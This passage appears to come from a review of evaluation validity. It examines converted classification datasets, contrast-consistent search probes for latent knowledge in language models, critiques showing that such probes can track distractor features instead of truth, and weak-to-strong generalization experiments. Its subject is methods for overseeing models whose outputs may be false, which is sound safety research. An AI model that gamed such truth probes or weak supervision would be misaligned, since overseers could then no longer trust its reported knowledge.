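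The tests used to judge the converted data have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues note that reliable labels for factual consistency are difficult to obtain because annotators often disagree. If one model scores a point lower than another on such a test, its answers may just match the standard of a minority of annotators. For subjective labels, Bean and colleagues recommend scoring methods that account for the spread of judgements instead of comparing every answer with a single judgement.

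### Validity across 445 benchmarks

Like many benchmarks, ALIGN assumes that its labels fit the concept it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Seventy-eight percent of the papers defined the concept their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those concepts were contested. Only 53 percent offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

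About four in ten benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks. Bean and colleagues prefer new data, because the makers of a reused dataset chose its items for another purpose. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. Those who reuse data should document every change, explain how it improves validity, and compare results on the old and new versions. For ALIGN's paraphrase data, this would mean comparing the original labels with fresh judgements of support.

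Assessing validity requires judgement, and two reviewers who independently examined the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The percentages are therefore approximate, but they are too low for this to change the overall conclusion.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to replace some of this judgement with a statistical model. The starting point is the factor model that psychologists use for human abilities:

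scores = loadings × abilities + error

A loading measures how strongly a benchmark's score depends on an underlying ability. Two mathematics benchmarks should both have high loadings on the same ability (convergent validity), and a history quiz should have a lower loading on it (discriminant validity).

The difficulty is that large models tend to do better at everything. Kearns cites two studies in which the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.56 and 0.73. Suppose that two tests each have a correlation of 0.8 with model size. Size alone would then produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them, even if they had nothing else in common. If the observed correlation is 0.70, the part that size does not explain is

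(0.70 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.17

A researcher who saw only the 0.70 might conclude that the tests measure the same ability. Kearns therefore uses a version of the factor model in which a model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities, together with measurement error, determine its scores. On results from a large public leaderboard, this version described the data more simply than the ordinary factor model. It also removed a dominant factor that had mostly reflected size, and predicted scores on new kinds of benchmark better than a rival method based on size.

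Such a model, applied to converted datasets, could show whether a "support" test measures anything beyond size or general similarity, but not whether the shared ability is support. Four paraphrase datasets converted by the same rule would all penalise a second text that leaves something out, so scores on them would correlate strongly and the datasets would appear to confirm one another. To find such an error, someone has to read a sample of pairs and apply the definition of support. With 400 pairs, an error rate of 3 percent would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, precise enough to reveal a serious problem. The sample should include pairs in which the second text only drops a detail, because errors that are rare overall may be common there.

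## Measuring truth and knowledge with converted classification datasets

ALIGN's developers renamed labels such as "paraphrase" and "relevant" as "aligned". Some AI safety researchers go further and treat the recorded answers in converted datasets as truths, or as things a language model knows. They are preparing for tasks on which nobody can check a model's answers. They cannot measure success on those tasks, so they test their methods on older datasets that have gold labels.

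### One film review, two answers

A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their errors even if it has the information to avoid them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to tell whether statements are true from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks without labels for a direction in the activations (a weighted sum of the numbers) that separates true statements from false ones.

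The conversion turns each item into two texts with opposite answers. For the film review "I loved this movie.", both texts ask whether the sentiment is positive or negative, but one ends with "positive" and the other with "negative". For a news article, a program pairs the correct topic with a randomly chosen wrong one. An item from RTE, an inference dataset, becomes a yes/no question about whether the premise implies the hypothesis.

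The two texts of a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the word, the researchers take the average activations of all texts with the first answer and subtract them from each of those texts, then do the same for the second answer. A small classifier called a probe converts the result into a probability that each text is true. Let p⁺ be the probability for the text ending in "positive" and p⁻ the probability for the other. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

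consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The confidence loss is zero when the probe firmly rejects at least one of the texts. For the film review, some possible outputs are:

| Probe's verdict | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
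| Positive | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Negative | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the top row this is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the probe classifies the review as positive.

The correct verdict and its opposite have the same loss, so training cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so a probe with 40 percent accuracy counts as having 60 percent. They also describe a way to identify the "true" end without labels, by combining statements with "and" or "or", but did not use it in their evaluation.

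### A gain of four points

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including BoolQ, RTE, QNLI and two sets of reviews, and balanced the labels in each. Across five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for zero-shot prompting adjusted so that the models gave both answers equally often. The averages exclude a sixth model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

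Most of CCS's gain over prompting came from one model, T5, on which CCS scored 71.5 percent and prompting scored 58.8 percent. Without T5, the average gain was just under 2 points, and on RoBERTa CCS did 2 points worse than prompting. A classifier trained with labels on the same activations averaged 83.7 percent, so the activations contained much more information about the answers than CCS extracted.

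CCS accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt. When the researchers put a series of absurd answers before each question, prompting accuracy on a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. A series of correct answers had a similar effect on the model's output, so the drop may have had more to do with the text being unusual than with it being false. This weakens the result as evidence that CCS can find the truth when a model's output is false.

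The converted labels fit their new name better than many of ALIGN's labels do. If a reviewer loved a film, "the sentiment is positive" is a true statement about the review. The weakness of these datasets is that truth coincides with other properties of an answer. The correct answer is usually also the one most people would give, and often the one a competent writer would put next, so a probe that tracked either property would also score well.

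### Any yes/no feature will do

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can bring the two losses to zero by tracking any yes/no feature of a question, not just truth. For example, a probe could track whether a film review mentions an actor by name, giving p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the review does, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it does not. In both cases the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so both losses are zero. The probe's final answer is then "positive" for every review that names an actor, whatever the reviewer thought of the film.

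They also proved that any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers while keeping the same loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the change replaces each probability p with 1 − p. The proof requires a slightly corrected confidence loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.

The proofs show that such probes exist in principle, but not that a weighted sum of a real model's activations can express every feature, or that training would find such a probe. To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added a distracting feature to film reviews and tested CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They also tested two standard methods that ignore consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into groups.

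In one experiment, "Banana" was added to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to about 50 percent for all three methods. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead. CCS did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

Another experiment added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to each review. All three methods mostly predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than represent what she believes.

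### How an added word misleads the probe

It is not obvious why "Banana" should matter, because it appears in both texts of a pair and should cancel out when the probe compares them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that models also represent combinations of features. Suppose one direction in the activations has these values:

| | Text says "positive" | Text says "negative" | Difference |
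|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt ends with "Banana" | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Prompt ends with "Shed" | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Each column averages zero, so subtracting the averages, as CCS does, changes nothing. The two texts in a pair always have opposite values, so a probe can be both consistent and confident, even though the sign of the difference depends only on the added word.

To fix this, Laurito and colleagues group pairs with similar activations and subtract the averages within each group. In a group that contains only "Banana" prompts, the texts with "positive" average +1 and those with "negative" average −1, so subtracting these averages reduces every value to zero. To avoid also removing information about truth, they group pairs by the average of the two texts' activations, which should not depend on which text is true.

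This raised CCS's average accuracy on the model Mistral-7B from 53 to 77 percent for reviews with random words added, and from 56 to 77 percent for reviews with Alice's opinion added. A classifier trained with labels reached 94 percent on the reviews with random words.

Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues had. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's opinion, although the average accuracy was low. They also failed to replicate the result of a subtler experiment, in which Alice answers questions about a text's topic but deliberately answers wrongly when the topic is a company. Almost half of Farquhar and colleagues' CCS probes had predicted her wrong answers, but Laurito and colleagues got high accuracy on three other models even without their remedy.

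Grouping did not make the method less sensitive to ordinary changes in the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 66 percent with a plain prompt and 76 percent when the prompt introduced a Professor Smith who had been told to research each claim carefully. With grouping, it scored 65 and 76 percent. Mentioning Professor Smith does not change whether a claim is true, so the probe must be responding to something that the mention does change, perhaps how the model represents a careful expert's answers.

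### The case from transfer

The strongest evidence for CCS is that its probes work on tasks they were not trained on. Burns and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others, including ones with different answer words. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Training one probe on all ten datasets gave 71.5 percent, so the tasks do not seem to need separate probes.

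Transfer between datasets is good evidence against the idea that CCS finds arbitrary features. A feature that tracks whether a review names an actor would not help a probe decide whether one sentence implies another. A habit of one dataset's writers, or a preference for "yes" over "no", should not transfer either. The models must represent something that the correct answers to these tasks have in common.

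Transfer cannot show that this common feature is truth, because the correct answers also share other properties, such as being what most people would say. Transfer is therefore convergent evidence for construct validity, without discriminant evidence. Two of the models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, had been fine-tuned on MNLI, which could have given them a general representation of whether an answer fits a text. That cannot be the whole explanation, since CCS scored 93.7 percent on Amazon reviews with a version of DeBERTa that had not been fine-tuned on MNLI.

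The consistency condition also doesn't seem to be what makes the method work. PCA, which ignores it, averaged 70.1 percent accuracy in the original experiments, about a point less than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. They also cite earlier work in which researchers constructed several different probes with both low loss and high accuracy, so a successful probe need not be the only candidate for "truth".

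### Data in which truth is not the most prominent feature

If CCS and similar methods find whatever is most prominent, they should work when truth is most prominent and fail otherwise. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to test this. They compared CCS and PCA with several other methods, including prompting and probes trained on an easier task with known answers.

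One test had Llama 3.1 8B choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added a feature to one solution, chosen at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with that solution, by less than 5 points when the feature was extra punctuation, and by less than 2 when it was a change of tense. Presumably the model represents agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense.

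Another test used LIAR, a dataset of political statements already labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, so it needed no added feature. With a prompt about political leaning, every method's predictions matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. This was also true with a prompt about factual accuracy, except for some methods that combined many PCA directions.

A small model may not encode whether a politician's claim is accurate. That would explain the low accuracy on that question, but not why the predictions followed political leaning. A user without labels would see confident, consistent predictions from the probe and have no sign that they tracked something other than accuracy.

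Conversion also produces balanced labels, which can make results look better than they would be in use. Canavan and colleagues tested methods for recognising malicious computer commands after training on data that were 99 or 100 percent safe, as real data often are. Only the probe trained on labelled examples from an easier task had an AUC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the smaller one. In a third test, the methods' confidence was about as high on political opinions, which have no agreed answer, as on mathematics.

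The main fault is therefore in CCS itself, because its losses do not distinguish truth from other features. The converted datasets had mostly suitable labels, but the fault was hard to see because they contained no feature more prominent than the correct answer. Inferring knowledge from accuracy is a further problem that better losses may not solve. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent the beliefs of many groups and individuals, since this helps predict what people write. Such beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so more consistency conditions might not separate the two.

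### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used converted datasets to study a different problem. People may one day have to train models that are more capable than they are, using labels that contain human mistakes. As a stand-in for this, the researchers had a small language model supervise a large one:

1. Fine-tune the small model on half of a dataset with the gold labels, and have it label the other half.
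2. Fine-tune the large model on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels, as a ceiling.

They did this with 22 language datasets, including BoolQ, PAWS, HellaSwag and part of ANLI, and made every task a yes/no question. In ANLI, they merged "neutral" with "contradiction". As in ALIGN, they split each multiple-choice question into separate items for the candidate answers, but they kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so guessing scores 50 percent.

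Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means that the large model (the "student") did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it matched its ceiling, the score it would reach if trained on gold labels. In the researchers' image-recognition experiment, the supervisor scored 56.6 percent, one student scored 64.2 and that student's ceiling was 74.9, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42. Another student scored only 60.7 percent, but its ceiling was 63.7, so its PGR was higher, at 0.58. PGR therefore measures how close a student comes to its own ceiling, and a higher value does not always mean a more accurate model.

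On the language datasets, students almost always outperformed their supervisors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was about 0.25. It rose to nearly 0.8 when the researchers changed the training to let the student trust its own judgement. They did this by replacing the weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own yes/no prediction

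For the largest students, α rose to 0.75. If the weak model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 but the student predicts "yes", the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student learns to keep its answer. The researchers set the cut-off for "yes" so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which suits the balanced labels that the conversion produced. They say this balancing usually made little difference but helped considerably in a few cases.

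Results were weaker outside the converted datasets. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, ordinary training on weak labels usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

### Recovering labels without the skill

Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as intuitively "everything the strong model knows" about a task. But the ceiling comes from fine-tuning on gold labels, which can also teach a model the dataset's artefacts. A student could close part of the gap to the ceiling by learning those artefacts from the weak labels.

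Suppose a cue in the wording gives the right answer for 85 percent of items. The weak model follows only this cue, and misreads it at random a fifth of the time. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 15 = 71 percent. Random errors form no pattern, so a strong student trained on these labels could learn the cue itself and score 85 percent. If the ceiling is 95 percent, then

PGR = (85 − 71) / (95 − 71) = 0.58

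The student has recovered more than half of the gap without using the intended skill. Chandak and colleagues found cues about this strong in HellaSwag when they tested with the options alone. The conversion shows one ending at a time, which may weaken the cue but does not remove it.

Nobody has shown that this explains the actual results, and some of them suggest that the student draws on what it learned in pretraining. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Fine-tuning on weak labels also made the correct answers easier to read from a model's activations. The accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the activations with gold labels rose from 72 to 78 percent, compared with 82 percent for fine-tuning the whole model on gold labels. But one would also expect both findings if the student had learned a cue more cleanly than its supervisor, because the gold labels agree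 with the cue too.

The researchers raise a separate concern they call pretraining leakage. The large models had probably read questions and answers much like those in the datasets, written by people who knew the answers. This could make the knowledge easier to bring out than knowledge no one has written down. The image experiment avoids this problem because the student had seen no labels in pretraining, and the student still outperformed its supervisor. However, the experiment does not rule out shortcuts, which images can also contain.

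### When teacher and student see different data

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied weak-to-strong generalization when the data contain a misleading cue. In pictures of cows and camels, for example, the background can mislead a model because cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. Exceptions, such as a cow in a desert, form a minority group. This group's share can differ between the data that train the weak model and the data the weak model labels for the student.

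They proved that, in a simplified mathematical model, the student outperforms its teacher if the two shares are equal and there are enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student may not outperform its teacher even with unlimited data. The error from the cue tends to grow with the square of the difference, so a gap of 30 percentage points can cause about nine times as much error as a gap of 10.

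Experiments on four image datasets agreed with the theory. When the teacher had learned from data with few exceptions, the student's advantage over it shrank as the student's data became more balanced, because the teacher labelled the added exceptions badly.

Liu and colleagues also retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalises it less for disagreeing with a wrong label. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Where the teacher's data had few exceptions and the student's had many, part of the benefit apparently came from dropping exceptions, which made the student's data more like the teacher's.

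In the language experiments, the teacher's and student's data came from two halves of the same dataset, so any artefact was probably about equally common in both. According to the theory, this is the most favourable case. The experiments stand in for a future situation in which people might label familiar problems and then rely on the model for unfamiliar ones, where the cues could be quite different. It is uncertain how far the theory applies to language, because the experiments that tested it on real data used only images and trained only the final layer of each model.

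Weak-to-strong training produces students that outperform their supervisors on the gold labels, and its developers present it as a proof of concept. The main fault is in inferring from a student's score that it has learned the concept. The data contribute to the problem because their artefacts allow a student to recover the labels without the skill.

Reporting results separately for items on which a known cue gives the wrong answer would help tell the two apart. In the invented example, the weak model gets 20 percent of those items right, because it sometimes misreads the cue, while the student gets none right. A student that had learned the intended skill would outperform the weak model on these items.
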